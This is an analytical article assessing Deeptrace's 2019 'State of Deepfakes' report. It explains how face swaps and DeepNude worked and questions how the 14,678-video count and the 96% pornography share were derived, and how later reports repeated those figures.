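# Deeptrace's 2019 report "The State of Deepfakes: Landscape, Threats, and Impact"

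## Deeptrace, deepfake technology in 2019 and the tools the report surveyed

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019) is a survey of fake videos and of the software, forums and sellers behind them. Henry Ajder, Giorgio Patrini, Francesco Cavalli and Laurence Cullen wrote it for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam cybersecurity company. The report is dated September 2019, and Deeptrace released it on 7 October. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with deep learning so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on examples. Deeptrace gathered its figures in June and July 2019 and its case studies until the end of August. It counted 14,678 deepfake videos on the open web and classed 96% of them as pornography. *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*,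 an article published on the day of release by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, called the report the first major audit of its kind.

Deeptrace had a commercial interest in the subject. Giorgio Patrini, its chief executive, founded the company in 2018 to build software that detects deepfakes and monitors their spread online. It later took the name Sensity, according to DLD's profile *Giorgio Patrini*. The Google News Initiative, which had funded the company with €50,000, also profiled it in *The public face of deepfake detection*. There, Patrini recalled that in 2019 "we were the only company able to gather concrete data" on the misuse of synthetic media. According to the profile, paid services would follow.

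A firm in that position gains customers when people believe the threat is large and growing. This commercial interest does not make the counts wrong, and Ajder was measured in interviews. He told Croft (2019), in *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket*, that truly indistinguishable deepfakes "aren't here on a large scale yet". The interest matters mainly because outsiders could not repeat the work. Deeptrace withheld the names of many websites and tools to avoid advertising them, and extracted some of its data with proprietary software. Siwei Lyu, who studies digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, and Siddharth Garg of New York University both thought the report a good start, but told IEEE Spectrum that a university should lead the next count and put it through peer review.

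Ajder and colleagues closed with five conclusions, which in paraphrase run as follows:

1. Growing numbers of forums, apps and services are turning the technology for making deepfakes into a commodity.
2. The number of deepfake videos online is rising fast, and the vast majority are pornographic.
3. Deepfake pornography is a global phenomenon with a large audience on several dedicated sites (websites that host nothing else), and it targets only women.
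4. Awareness of deepfakes is enough by itself to destabilise politics, because it undermines trust in videos of public figures.
5. Deepfakes give criminals sophisticated new means of fraud and of social engineering, which is tricking people, rather than breaking into machines, to get money or information.

The first conclusion is based on the survey of tools, so how far that conclusion holds depends on what the tools could do in 2019.

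### How a face swap works

Most deepfakes at the time were face swaps, which put one person's face on another person's body in existing footage. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which Lyu co-wrote, described the method behind many of the videos then online. The software finds the original person's face in each frame, marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, rotates and scales the face to a standard position, and crops it. It then feeds the crop into an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the face into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder rebuilds a face from that code.

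The swap depends on using one encoder for everybody and a separate decoder for each person. During training the software takes a face x of A, encodes it, rebuilds it with A's decoder, and adjusts both networks to shrink the difference between the original and the copy. It does the same for B with B's decoder. If E is the encoder and D_A and D_B are the decoders, training minimises

|x − D_A(E(x))| over A's faces, and |x − D_B(E(x))| over B's faces,

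where the bars stand for the total of the pixel-by-pixel differences. Because the encoder has to serve both people, the code comes to hold what does not depend on identity, chiefly the expression, while each decoder learns what its own person looks like. To make the fake, the software encodes a frame of A and hands the code to the wrong decoder, D_B(E(x)). The result is B's face with A's expression. The software then warps this face back to its place in the frame, trims it with a mask and smooths the edges.

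The basic version of the method typically produced faces of only 64 by 64 or 128 by 128 pixels. Li and colleagues listed blurred faces, visible seams and mismatched skin tones as the usual flaws. Garg thought that people believe such a video only if they willingly suspend disbelief, which viewers of pornography readily do.

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member, "deepfakes", who posted face-swap pornography of famous actresses in late 2017. Ajder and colleagues wrote that this user opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017, and Anderson, of Stanford University, gave the same date. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) credited the forum to fans of the user's videos instead. Reddit removed it on 7 February 2018, when it had nearly 90,000 subscribers, under a revised rule against involuntary pornography. The ban came too late to contain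 the technique, because another member had released a program that was much easier to use in early January, as DW reported in *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018), and users were already moving to other platforms.

### Research papers as a measure of progress

Ajder and colleagues gave most of their technical attention to a different design, the generative adversarial network or GAN. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other: one produces fakes, and the other tries to tell them from real data. They called it the most popular technique for synthetic media, and to show its progress they counted the papers in a large online archive that mentioned GANs in the title or abstract. There were 3 in 2014, the year of the invention, then 9, 74, 469 and, in 2018, 932. For 2019 they had 704 papers up to 29 July and scaled these to a full year:

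704 × 12/7 ≈ 1,207.

The scaling assumes a constant monthly rate from August to December, which is probably cautious for a field growing this quickly.

The count is a much less clear guide to deepfake tools. Deeptrace read it as an indirect sign of how fast GANs were improving and of how the research was reaching people outside universities. But a paper about turning sketches into photographs adds as much to the total as one about faces, and the face-swap method described above has no second network to evaluate the fakes. It learns by copying faces and correcting its errors. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), the developers of one of the most widely used face-swap programs, described the same shared encoder. Their program also learned from reconstruction error by default, with optional GAN training to make the details of the face look more realistic. There were exceptions, since one of the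 five open-source programs that Li and colleagues listed has "GAN" in its name.

Lyu's own objection was milder and concerned future deepfakes. Deeptrace expected GANs to lead to more sophisticated fakes, such as swaps of whole bodies; Lyu doubted that the focus should be on GANs alone and pointed out that his method used a different kind of encoder. The architecture of the programs people were actually running is a stronger argument against the paper count, which mainly documents a boom in research on image generation. Even so, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) still described the face-swap programs of the 2010s as mainly GAN-based and cited Deeptrace in support.

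### Forums, programs and prices

The claim about commodities is better supported by the survey of places where people learned to make deepfakes or paid others to make them. Ajder and colleagues found 20 forums and creation communities, on deepfake pornography sites and on general platforms such as Reddit and 4chan. Thirteen of them disclosed their membership, for a total of 95,791. That total counts people once for each forum they joined, and it omits the other seven communities. It is also hard to interpret as growth, because the single Reddit forum had almost as many subscribers before its removal a year and a half earlier.

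GitHub stars are the only measure in this part of the survey that is tracked over time. GitHub is a website where programmers publish source code, and a star works like a bookmark or a "like". Ajder and colleagues charted the stars of the two best-maintained face-swap projects, which they did not name, from their first uploads to July 2019, when the larger had about 20,000. IEEE Spectrum added that there were eight such projects in all, each a version of the Reddit user's original program. Stars indicate programmers' interest but not how many people ran the code or what they made with it. The chart is difficult to check because it shows two projects, while the database query in the report's appendix selects only one.

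Many of the downloadable programs required some knowledge of programming and a powerful graphics processor. The authors judged them unsuitable for amateurs, although step-by-step tutorials and better interfaces were making them easier to use. Nearly all of the programs swapped faces, and one cloned voices.

People without the skill to make a deepfake could pay for one. Service portals were websites where customers uploaded photos or videos of the chosen person and received a finished deepfake. One portal required 250 photos and two days of processing, and the lowest price Deeptrace found was $2.99 a video. Individual sellers also advertised on forums and freelance marketplaces, with prices such as $30 for a custom face swap and $10 for every 50 words of cloned speech.

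These are asking prices. Ajder and colleagues did not report how many portals or sellers they found, or whether anybody bought. According to IEEE Spectrum, which described the number of apps and services as small, Ajder did not test the quality of what the services delivered. The survey therefore supports a narrower claim than the first conclusion. By mid-2019 a person with a few dollars and no training could order a deepfake from a stranger, but a survey of forums and prices at one point in time cannot show that this market was growing.

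### DeepNude

The report's most vivid evidence for commodification is DeepNude, a nudification app that turned a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. It made still images, not videos, and did not swap faces. Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* brought it to public notice in June 2019. The anonymous creator told Vice that he had built it on pix2pix, an open-source GAN from the University of California, Berkeley, so Deeptrace's emphasis on GANs fitted this tool, at least. He said he had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women. The app worked only on women, and when Vice's reporters gave it a picture of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva.

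The app ran on an ordinary Windows or Linux computer and took about 30 seconds to produce an image. The free version covered its output with a large watermark. A $50 licence removed the watermark and left a small stamp reading "FAKE" in one corner, which a user could crop out. Vice and Ajder and colleagues dated the launch to 23 June 2019, while The Next Web (2019) put it in March.

Vice's article appeared on Wednesday 26 June, and the rush of visitors overwhelmed the site. The next day the creators withdrew the app. They said in a statement, quoted in CNN's *A terrifying app for making any woman appear naked was killed off* (2019), that misuse was too likely if 500,000 people had the program, and added, "We don't want to make money this way." They offered refunds, but the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* noted that copies already on people's computers would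 still work.

Ajder and colleagues reported 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June, most of them probably within the 24 hours after the article. The only source for both totals is the advertisement in which the creators later offered the business for sale. Ding and colleagues repeated the user figure in 2026 without mentioning that it came from the sellers.

DeepNude's creators had expected copies to circulate, and copies did so within days. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reported cracked versions on file-sharing networks, some with malware, and a chat server with more than 20,000 members who wanted the software. Programmers had fixed bugs, removed the watermarks and reverse-engineered the code. The pirated copies included the trained model, so they still worked after the original download server was shut down. In mid-July, Poynter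 (2019) reported that the program was still available on a popular code-hosting site.

Two new service portals offered what they called an improved DeepNude, at prices from $1 per photo to $20 for a month of unlimited use. DeepNude's creators listed the business on an online marketplace for $30,000, three weeks after saying they did not want to make money this way, and an anonymous buyer bought it. The report's text dates the listing to 19 July, but its appendix says the listing was consulted on 18 July.

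### What became of the prediction

Ajder and colleagues expected DeepNude to "continue to spread and mutate like a virus" and to be difficult to counter. Later research supports this prediction for nudification tools in general, but not clearly for DeepNude itself. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, attributes the great expansion since then to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to turn random noise into a picture step by step. DeepNude used a different technology, a GAN. It may not have been the first app of its kind, since some nudification sites claim to have operated since 2018. Although the product is gone, 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reported in 2025 that searching for its name on any of three major search engines still led to working tools.

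The scale is now far greater than anything in the 2019 survey. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that works on extremism, studied 31 such websites and found that they received 21 million visits a month. A year later, its *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 that were reachable from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, two checked that users were adults. The two site counts can't be used to measure growth, because the earlier study followed one cluster of related sites and the later one searched more widely. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* is a better guide to the trend. It put the traffic of ten leading sites at over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before, so traffic is still heavy but no longer growing rapidly.

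Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 popular nudification sites and found that most of them explicitly target women. In a companion article, *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) reported an average price of $0.64 and found that none of the 20 sites checked whether the person in the photo had consented. They compared that price with the average of $87.50 that makers on a now-defunct deepfake forum charged for a commissioned video, and interpreted the difference as a collapse in barriers to entry.

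The price difference is partly that between a still image and a custom video. In 2019, the DeepNude imitators' portals charged $1 for a fake nude photo, so the later average is about a third lower. A freelance seller was asking $30 for a face-swap video that year, well below the later price of $87.50. With so few prices this is only suggestive, but fake nude photos apparently became a commodity, more than the face-swap videos that Deeptrace had set out to count.

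The prediction that such tools would be difficult to counter has held up well. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub proposed an explicit ban on projects designed for making non-consensual intimate images, almost five years after programmers had posted DeepNude's code there. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a 2025 investigation for the publication Indicator, called the trade "remarkably resilient" after two years of lawsuits, regulation and removals. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites in that investigation, according to beSpacific's summary. Some operators sell ready-made software that lets customers open new nudification sites under other names, so closing one site does little to reduce the supply. A dedicated app is also no longer necessary.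 In December 2025, as Ding and colleagues recount, users of a large social network generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with its built-in general-purpose chatbot.

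## How the 14,678 videos were counted and what the 96% figure measures

Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos and found that 96% of them were pornography, two figures people still quote. Ajder and colleagues searched several kinds of website, used a different method for each, and added up the results, so the percentage does not come from a random sample.

### Where Deeptrace looked

To count deepfakes on mainstream pornography sites, Deeptrace chose the ten most visited sites in an online ranking, searched for "deepfake" or "deepfakes" with each site's search engine and recorded the number of videos returned. One site had blocked the word, so Deeptrace searched it by hand and still found several deepfakes. Eight of the ten sites hosted deepfakes, as CNN reported, and the total was 802 videos.

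Deeptrace looked for sites dedicated to deepfake pornography by searching Google for "deepfake porn portal" and "deepfake porn website", and followed links from deepfake forums to sites missing from the results. According to CNN, it ended up with nine sites. Because these sites hosted only deepfakes, Deeptrace counted every video on them, 13,254 in all. For five of the nine, it used a scraper, a program that extracts the contents of web pages. It did not explain how it counted the videos on the other four.

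A YouTube search for "deepfake" also returned many videos about deepfakes, so Deeptrace counted only videos from channels and creators that published deepfakes exclusively or mostly. Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion hosted far fewer deepfakes, and a keyword search was enough for them. Deeptrace then checked each video from these four sites by hand. It left out Reddit because almost all the deepfakes posted there were also on YouTube.

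"The State of Deepfakes" mentions no such check for the pornography. A video on the mainstream pornography sites could have "deepfake" in its title without being one, and Ajder and colleagues had noticed much the same problem on YouTube. The YouTube rule also excluded any deepfake on a channel that mostly published other things. BuzzFeed's 2018 fake of Barack Obama, which the report presents as a famous early example, would not qualify if it appeared on a news publisher's channel. The list of sources omits Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. These choices all tend to raise the share of pornography. The limit of ten mainstream pornography sites tends to lower it, since smaller sites probably hosted deepfakes too.

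### The calculation and how far it can move

The pornographic total is 13,254 + 802 = 14,056, which gives

14,056 / 14,678 ≈ 95.8%.

That leaves 622 videos for YouTube and the three smaller hosts together. Patrini told Vice that the 14 YouTube channels Deeptrace analysed held fewer than 500 videos. The 96% figure therefore measures what share of the videos Deeptrace found were on pornography sites.

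Deeptrace counted only 622 non-pornographic videos, so missing a modest number of others would change the percentage noticeably. If it missed m non-pornographic videos and no pornographic ones, the pornographic share would be 14,056 / (14,678 + m), which falls to 90% when m is 940 and to 50% when m is 13,434. The 90% case is easy to imagine, since it means Deeptrace found 622 of 1,562 non-pornographic videos while searching only specialist channels on YouTube. The 50% case is much less likely, because it means Deeptrace found only 622 of 14,056, or one in 23.

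Missed pornographic videos would raise the share again, but Deeptrace would have had to miss about 21,000 of them to offset 940 missed non-pornographic videos and restore the original 95.8%. The count is therefore good evidence that most of the deepfake videos people could readily find in 2019 were pornography, but it does not support a figure as exact as 96%.

Duplicates would affect the 96% share less than the total of 14,678. Ajder and colleagues do not say that they removed copies, so a video posted on three sites may have been counted three times. Even if all the duplicates were pornographic, they would have to make up 8,458 of the 14,056 pornographic videos, or 60%, to lower the share to 90%.

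### The two doubtful sites

Some of the videos may not have been deepfakes, because two of the dedicated sites hosted material possibly made without AI. This material could be shallowfakes, which are videos made misleading by simple editing. Neither site explained how its videos were made, and one showed some of its content only to paying members. Deeptrace counted everything on both sites. It did not disclose how many videos that was, but a minimum can be estimated from other published figures.

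Patrini told Vice that the five dedicated sites the company analysed in detail held 7,144 videos. The authors had chosen these five as the largest after setting the two doubtful sites aside. If there were nine dedicated sites, two smaller ones remain, and the reasoning runs as follows:

- The four sites outside the detailed analysis held 13,254 − 7,144 = 6,110 videos.
- The smallest of the five analysed sites held at most a fifth of 7,144, which is 1,428 in whole videos.
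- Neither of the two smaller sites can have held more than that, so together they held at most 2,856.
- The two doubtful sites therefore held at least 6,110 − 2,856 = 3,254.

Removing those videos, which are 22% of the count, leaves 11,424, of which 10,802 (94.6%) are pornographic. If the two smaller sites were almost empty, the doubtful sites held nearly 6,110 videos, and removing those would leave about 8,570, of which about 93% would be pornographic.

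This estimate assumes that CNN's figure of nine sites is right, that all the numbers date from the same time, and that 7,144 covers every video on the five sites. The last assumption matters most. If Patrini's figure included only videos whose subjects Deeptrace could identify, the five sites held more than 7,144, and every 100 extra videos would lower the minimum by 140. The figure of 11,424 is not a corrected total, because only some of the videos on the two sites were in doubt. The 96% share barely depends on these videos, but more than a fifth of the headline total may come from sites where Deeptrace could not tell how some videos were made.

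### Growth since December 2018

Ajder and colleagues compared their total with the 7,964 videos Deeptrace had found in December 2018 and described the increase as "almost 100%". The actual increase was 84% (14,678 / 7,964 − 1), as CNN reported. The Next Web (2019) rounded the increase up to 100%, and IEEE Spectrum wrote that the number had doubled. The exaggeration is small, since at a steady growth rate the number would have doubled in about eight months instead of seven.

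A more serious problem is that the report gives no method for the first count. Quartz wrote that the company had used "roughly the same sources" both times. Deeptrace may still have found sites in 2019 that already existed in December 2018, so part of the growth may have come from better searching. If the two doubtful sites were missing from the first count, the increase on the remaining sites would be 43% at most. IEEE Spectrum reported that the share of pornography had stayed the same, but Ajder and colleagues published no share for December.

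Sam Gregory, program director of the human rights organisation Witness, called the increase a "troubling sign" but told CNN that the number was not yet growing exponentially. Two counts are not enough to tell whether growth is exponential, because any two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential curve.

Quartz and City A.M.'s *Number of deepfake videos online almost doubles* both misprinted the total as 14,698 instead of 14,678. City A.M. also dated the count to the previous month, although Deeptrace had finished it in July. The 20 extra videos make no difference to the percentages, but a later text that gives 14,698 probably relied on news coverage.

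### What the search could not find

Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that his team largely skipped the dark web because searching it for deepfakes was so difficult. The team also searched mostly English-language sites. Patrini told CNN that the team was surprised to find so many videos of Asian celebrities even on those sites, which suggests that a search in Korean or Chinese would have found many more.

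The count also missed deepfakes shared in private messages, which is why GBV Learning Network's *What You Need To Know About Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* calls 14,678 an underestimate. The same page wrongly places the videos on mainstream pornography and video-hosting sites, when 90% of them were on dedicated deepfake sites.

Deeptrace's count omits unlabelled fakes because its searches depended on somebody having called a video, channel or website a deepfake. This is the most important omission for anyone who uses the 96% to compare pornography with politics or fraud. CNN pointed out that creators do not always label their deepfakes, and people who want to deceive viewers have good reason not to. Makers of face-swap pornography, by contrast, advertise the technique because it attracts their audience. The remaining 4% therefore consists of openly acknowledged fakes and is a poor guide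 to how many deceptive ones were in circulation.

In the foreword, Patrini described all of the 96% as non-consensual, but this is also an assumption, because the method includes no step for checking whether the people shown had agreed. The assumption is reasonable for videos of famous actresses and singers, who make up nearly all the people Deeptrace identified on the pornography sites.

Outside experts welcomed the report but did not test its numbers. Hany Farid, who studies synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told IEEE Spectrum that little in it would surprise specialists but that there was "a lot of value" in trying to understand the landscape. Siwei Lyu thought it was useful to lawmakers as a collection of facts that researchers already knew, and Siddharth Garg similarly said that policymakers need to know what deepfakes are being used for. These comments suggest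 that specialists already believed pornography was the main use, which gives some independent support to the overall finding but not to the 96% figure.

Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, said in a comment for the report that he expected deepfakes to become better, cheaper and easier to make, and urged governments to invest in measuring such technologies. Lyu suggested that the US National Science Foundation could pay for the university-led count that he and Garg wanted. The most often quoted later totals came instead from companies and one anonymous researcher.

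### Why the later counts do not form a series

Deeptrace, which later became Sensity, continued to count deepfake videos. The Hindu reported its June 2020 total, which was twice January's, and a research review titled *Deepfake* gives its December 2020 total. *AI-powered tools and the creation of deepfakes*, a page by the New Zealand government's Classification Office, puts the share of deepfakes that were non-consensual pornography at 90% to 95% at the end of that year. In 2023 another cybersecurity firm, Security Hero, published a report also titled *State of Deepfakes*, which the Northern Irish fact-checking organisation FactCheckNI has summarised. WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) presented the work of a researcher who asked to remain anonymous to avoid harassment.

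| Date | Who counted | Videos | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Deeptrace | 7,964 | Deepfake videos; method unpublished |
| June–July 2019 | Deeptrace | 14,678 | Deepfake videos, 96% pornographic |
| June 2020 | Deeptrace | 49,081 | Deepfake videos |
| December 2020 | Sensity | 85,047 | Deepfake videos, 90–95% pornographic |
| 2023 | Security Hero | 95,820 | Deepfake videos, 98% pornographic |
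| September 2023 | Anonymous researcher | 244,625 | Pornographic deepfakes on 35 websites |

*Deepfake* calculates an increase of 968% between December 2018 and December 2020 from three of the company's own totals. These figures at least come from one firm, but some of the increase may again reflect better searching.

Counts by different researchers contradict each other. WIRED's researcher found that people had uploaded 73,000 videos to the 35 sites in 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023, which leaves about 58,600 of the total for all earlier years. Yet Sensity had counted some 85,000 deepfakes by the end of 2020, and the low end of its estimate implies that about 76,500 of them were pornographic. Some sites may have closed or deleted videos in the meantime, and the counts may have covered different sites, which could explain part of the gap.

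Security Hero's total is equally hard to reconcile with other counts. It is only 13% higher than Sensity's from the end of 2020, although WIRED's researcher recorded 186,000 uploads in 2022 and 2023 alone. Security Hero said it had reviewed more than 100 websites and 85 dedicated channels, but it found about two fifths as many videos as the researcher found on 35 sites. Even the researcher's total leaves out social media, private sharing, photos and about 300 general pornography sites that also hosted deepfakes.

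Security Hero's best-known growth figure, a 550% increase since 2019, matches the rise from Deeptrace's 14,678 videos to Security Hero's 95,820, so it compares counts by two different companies. The companies searched in similar ways. Euronews (2023) described analysts looking at the ten most visited pornography sites, seven of which hosted deepfakes, and at the ten leading dedicated sites. This similarity makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but it also means that the two companies' percentages probably share the same bias towards pornography.

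For that reason, the change from 96% to 98% is weak evidence of a trend. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a study of tools for imitating real people with image generators, says the trend had "intensified" by 2023. But a slightly different search of YouTube could easily produce a difference of two percentage points between two companies' figures, and Sensity's estimate for 2020 was lower than both. The 2025 study also applies the 2019 figure to "all deepfake content online", although Deeptrace counted only videos. By 2023 that distinction mattered a great deal because, according to WIRED, people had probably made millions of fake images with face-swap and nudification apps.

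### How a 2019 figure became a current one

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, reviews research on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its first edition (2025) attributed the 96% figure to a 2019 study. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped the date. Their summary of the section on AI-generated content reads "Studies show that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic", while the main text attributes the figure to "one study". The only source cited there is Ajder and colleagues, so the plural "studies" and the present tense both rest on a single count from the summer of 2019.

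Bengio and colleagues also write, in the same section, that comprehensive and reliable statistics on harm from fake content do not exist. That is a fair description of the evidence, and they should have applied the same caveat to the 96% figure.

The figure had come up in the Northern Ireland Assembly on 26 January 2026, a week before the new edition appeared, in a debate about online safety and violence against women and girls. Gerry Carroll of People Before Profit said that 96% of deepfakes "are non-consensual pornography". Connie Egan of the Alliance Party and Diane Forsythe of the Democratic Unionist Party cited Security Hero's 98% instead. Forsythe said that the company had assessed all deepfake videos online, which no count has done. She also applied the 550% increase to pornographic deepfakes, whereas Security Hero had given it for deepfake videos of every kind.

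FactCheckNI asked the three politicians for their sources. Carroll's office had taken its figures from a press release by the End Violence Against Women Coalition, a British campaign group, which cited Sensity. By the time the 96% figure was used in the debate, its date had been dropped.

FactCheckNI restored the date and noted that both reports came from cybersecurity companies, not academic researchers. It concluded that evidence supported all the figures and suggested that the 98% should perhaps take precedence because it was newer. Its main reservation was that the technology was changing quickly. It did not ask how either company had searched for non-pornographic videos, although the percentages depend mostly on this. It then cited the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* as more recent research. It recognised that the first edition had used the same study as Carroll,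 but wrote only that the second mentioned "similar statistics". The second edition's only source for the 96% is Deeptrace's count, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

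## The pornography sites, their audience and the people shown

The nine dedicated sites held 94% of the pornographic videos in Deeptrace's count, an average of about 1,470 each. The rest were on eight mainstream pornography sites, which averaged about 100 each.

Ajder and colleagues traced the earliest domain registration among the dedicated sites to February 2018, the month Reddit removed the original deepfakes forum. MrDeepFakes, which grew into the largest open community for deepfake pornography, opened about a week after the removal, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025). Deeptrace did not name the nine sites, but the timing suggests that the ban drove makers of these videos to websites that had no reason to delete them.

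All nine sites carried advertising, which Ajder and colleagues took as a sign of a possible business opportunity, but Deeptrace had no figures for what the owners earned. A later case gives a rough idea. According to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026), French investigators searching the home of a man accused of running a site with four million views a month found about $64,000 in cryptocurrency from advertising. He may have earned and spent more, but the sum is modest for an audience of that size.

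### 134 million views

Deeptrace's figure for the audience is 134,364,438 views on the "top four" dedicated sites. They are four of the five sites that it analysed in detail, because the fifth did not show views. If the five held 7,144 videos, the average on the four was at least

134,364,438 / 7,144 ≈ 18,800 views per video.

The view counts show that the videos had a large audience, but not how many people were in it, because one person can watch many videos or the same one repeatedly. The counts also came from the sites themselves, which had an interest in looking popular to advertisers.

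The audience later grew. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues collected public data from that site in October and November 2023. They found 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, about eleven times Deeptrace's total for four sites. Videos averaged roughly 35,000 views, but the median was 14,300, so a minority of very popular videos accounted for much of the viewing.

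### How Deeptrace identified the people shown

Deeptrace analysed the people shown on the five dedicated sites and, for comparison, on 14 YouTube channels that published non-pornographic deepfakes. Nobody looked at faces to do this. The procedure had three steps:

1. Deeptrace's software collected the title and other details of every video.
2. If the code of the web page named the person shown, Deeptrace used that name. Otherwise it ran the title through spaCy, a program that picks out names in text, and staff edited and checked the results.
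3. Deeptrace looked up each name in Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and took the person's gender, nationality and profession from the entry.

Ajder and colleagues wrote that they could name the people in almost every video. They did not report the more important figure, how many of those names had a Wikidata entry. Wikidata covers notable people, so a former girlfriend or a colleague usually has no entry and would be missing from the statistics even if the video's title gave her full name. If she shared a name with an actress, the lookup might count her as the actress. The search also tolerated misspellings, which helps find celebrities but makes such false matches more likely.

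Both errors inflate the share of celebrities. Deeptrace found that 99% of the people it could look up on the pornography sites worked in entertainment. If, for example, it couldn't look up 14% of all the people shown, and none of those were entertainers, the true figure would be about 85% (99% × 86%).

Öhman (2025), in *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?*, called the report's design "questionable" and objected to the automated recognition of names. When he labelled deepfakes from YouTube and TikTok by hand, he found that many showed famous people without naming them. Others named people who did not appear, presumably to attract viewers, or named a film character instead of the actor. His objection is strong for YouTube but weaker for pornography sites, where videos attract viewers mainly through the celebrity's name. On MrDeepFakes, more than 90% of videos came with the name of the person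 shown. Öhman also wrongly described the report as covering only pornography, although he later cited its figure for women on YouTube.

### What the lookup found

| | Five dedicated pornography sites | 14 YouTube channels |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 39% |
| Men | 0% | 61% |
| American | 41% | 73% |
| South Korean | 25% | 2% |
| Entertainment | 99% | 81% |
| News and media | 1% | 5% |
| Politicians | under 1% | 12% |
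| Business owners | under 1% | 2% |

The contrast between women and men is the firmest result, because it is large and there is no obvious reason why the people missing from Wikidata should mostly be men. It covers only the five sites, which held about half of the pornographic videos. Deeptrace did not analyse the people on the mainstream sites. Headlines implied a broader finding, and CNN wrote that all of the pornographic content featured women. The figures also leave out the performers whose bodies appear under the swapped faces. Han and colleagues pointed out that the videos harm these sex workers too, because they have not consented to this use of their work.

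The nationality figures are harder to interpret because Ajder and colleagues sometimes gave shares of "subjects" and sometimes shares of videos, and the two can differ widely when one singer appears in more than a hundred videos. They concluded that deepfake pornography was "increasingly global", but they had no earlier figures for comparison. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) reported that people in China and South Korea were making most of the content, but Deeptrace had measured the nationality of the people shown, not of the makers. In his foreword, Patrini said only that Chinese and South Korean web users contributed significantly to the creation and use of the tools, and he gave no number.

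Ajder and colleagues also listed the ten women who appeared most often, identifying them by nationality and profession but not by name. Seven were actresses (three American, two British, one Australian and one Israeli) and three were South Korean musicians. A British actress came first with 257 videos, followed by two of the musicians with 167 and 134. The tenth woman appeared in 103. The musician in third place had the most views, 5.9 million, slightly more than the actress in first place.

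The ten women made 1,333 appearances in total, equal to about 19% of the 7,144 videos, so makers were concentrating heavily on a few stars.

### A misreading of the YouTube column

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) presented the YouTube figures as evidence of abuse. It stated that 99% of deepfake abuse on pornography sites and 81% on YouTube targeted female entertainers, and that another 12% on YouTube targeted female politicians.

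Deeptrace's data rule out the claim about entertainers. Of the people on the YouTube channels, 81% were entertainers but only 39% were women, so at most 39% were female entertainers and at least 42% were male ones. Deeptrace did not break professions down by gender, so the 12% who were politicians may all have been men.

"Abuse" is also the wrong word for most of these videos. Deeptrace chose the channels as examples of non-pornographic deepfakes, and Patrini told CNN that those his team found on YouTube and Reddit were "fairly innocuous". CNN gave the example of a montage of Elon Musk as a baby. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), dropped the claim about female politicians from its section on sexual content.

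Öhman's later sample makes the claim look even less plausible. He searched for "deepfake" on TikTok in March 2023 and on YouTube in August. Of the 1,394 videos in his study, 859 showed or imitated real people. Only six videos, all from TikTok, featured a female politician.

Öhman's results otherwise agree with Deeptrace's that most people shown outside pornography are men, but the size of the majority varies. Men were 89% of the people shown on YouTube and 72% on TikTok, where a single dance trend using one woman's face accounted for most of the women. Security Hero's 2023 report had instead found that 77% of the people shown outside pornography sites were women. Öhman suggested that sampling explains the differences, because both companies started from channels devoted to deepfakes while he used the platforms' search results. Deeptrace sampled only 14 channels, so a few prolific creators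 who each had a favourite actor could have shifted its percentages considerably. Öhman's own YouTube figures come from 137 videos, which one person labelled.

Öhman also suggested that people watch deepfakes on mainstream platforms at least as much as on pornography sites. He compared just over a billion views in his sample with the 303 million that Security Hero reported for the ten leading dedicated sites. Security Hero's figure is probably far too low for this comparison, because Han and colleagues found five times as many views on MrDeepFakes alone in the same year.

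### The people on MrDeepFakes

The study by Han and colleagues, which did not depend on Wikidata, is the best check on Deeptrace's pornography column. They found 3,803 named people on MrDeepFakes and used search engines, news stories and social media profiles to investigate the 1,942 who appeared most often. Those 1,942 people accounted for over 95% of the videos.

Women made up 95.3% of the people shown, so Deeptrace's claim that deepfake pornography "exclusively" targets women was slightly too strong for the wider phenomenon. Several buyers on the site's forum offered to pay more for videos of men because suitable collections of men's face images were rarer.

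Most of the 1,942 people were again performers: 58% were actors and 30% were musicians, and some were both. Han and colleagues also found 43 political figures, about 2% of the total, while Deeptrace's chart for pornography sites includes no politicians.

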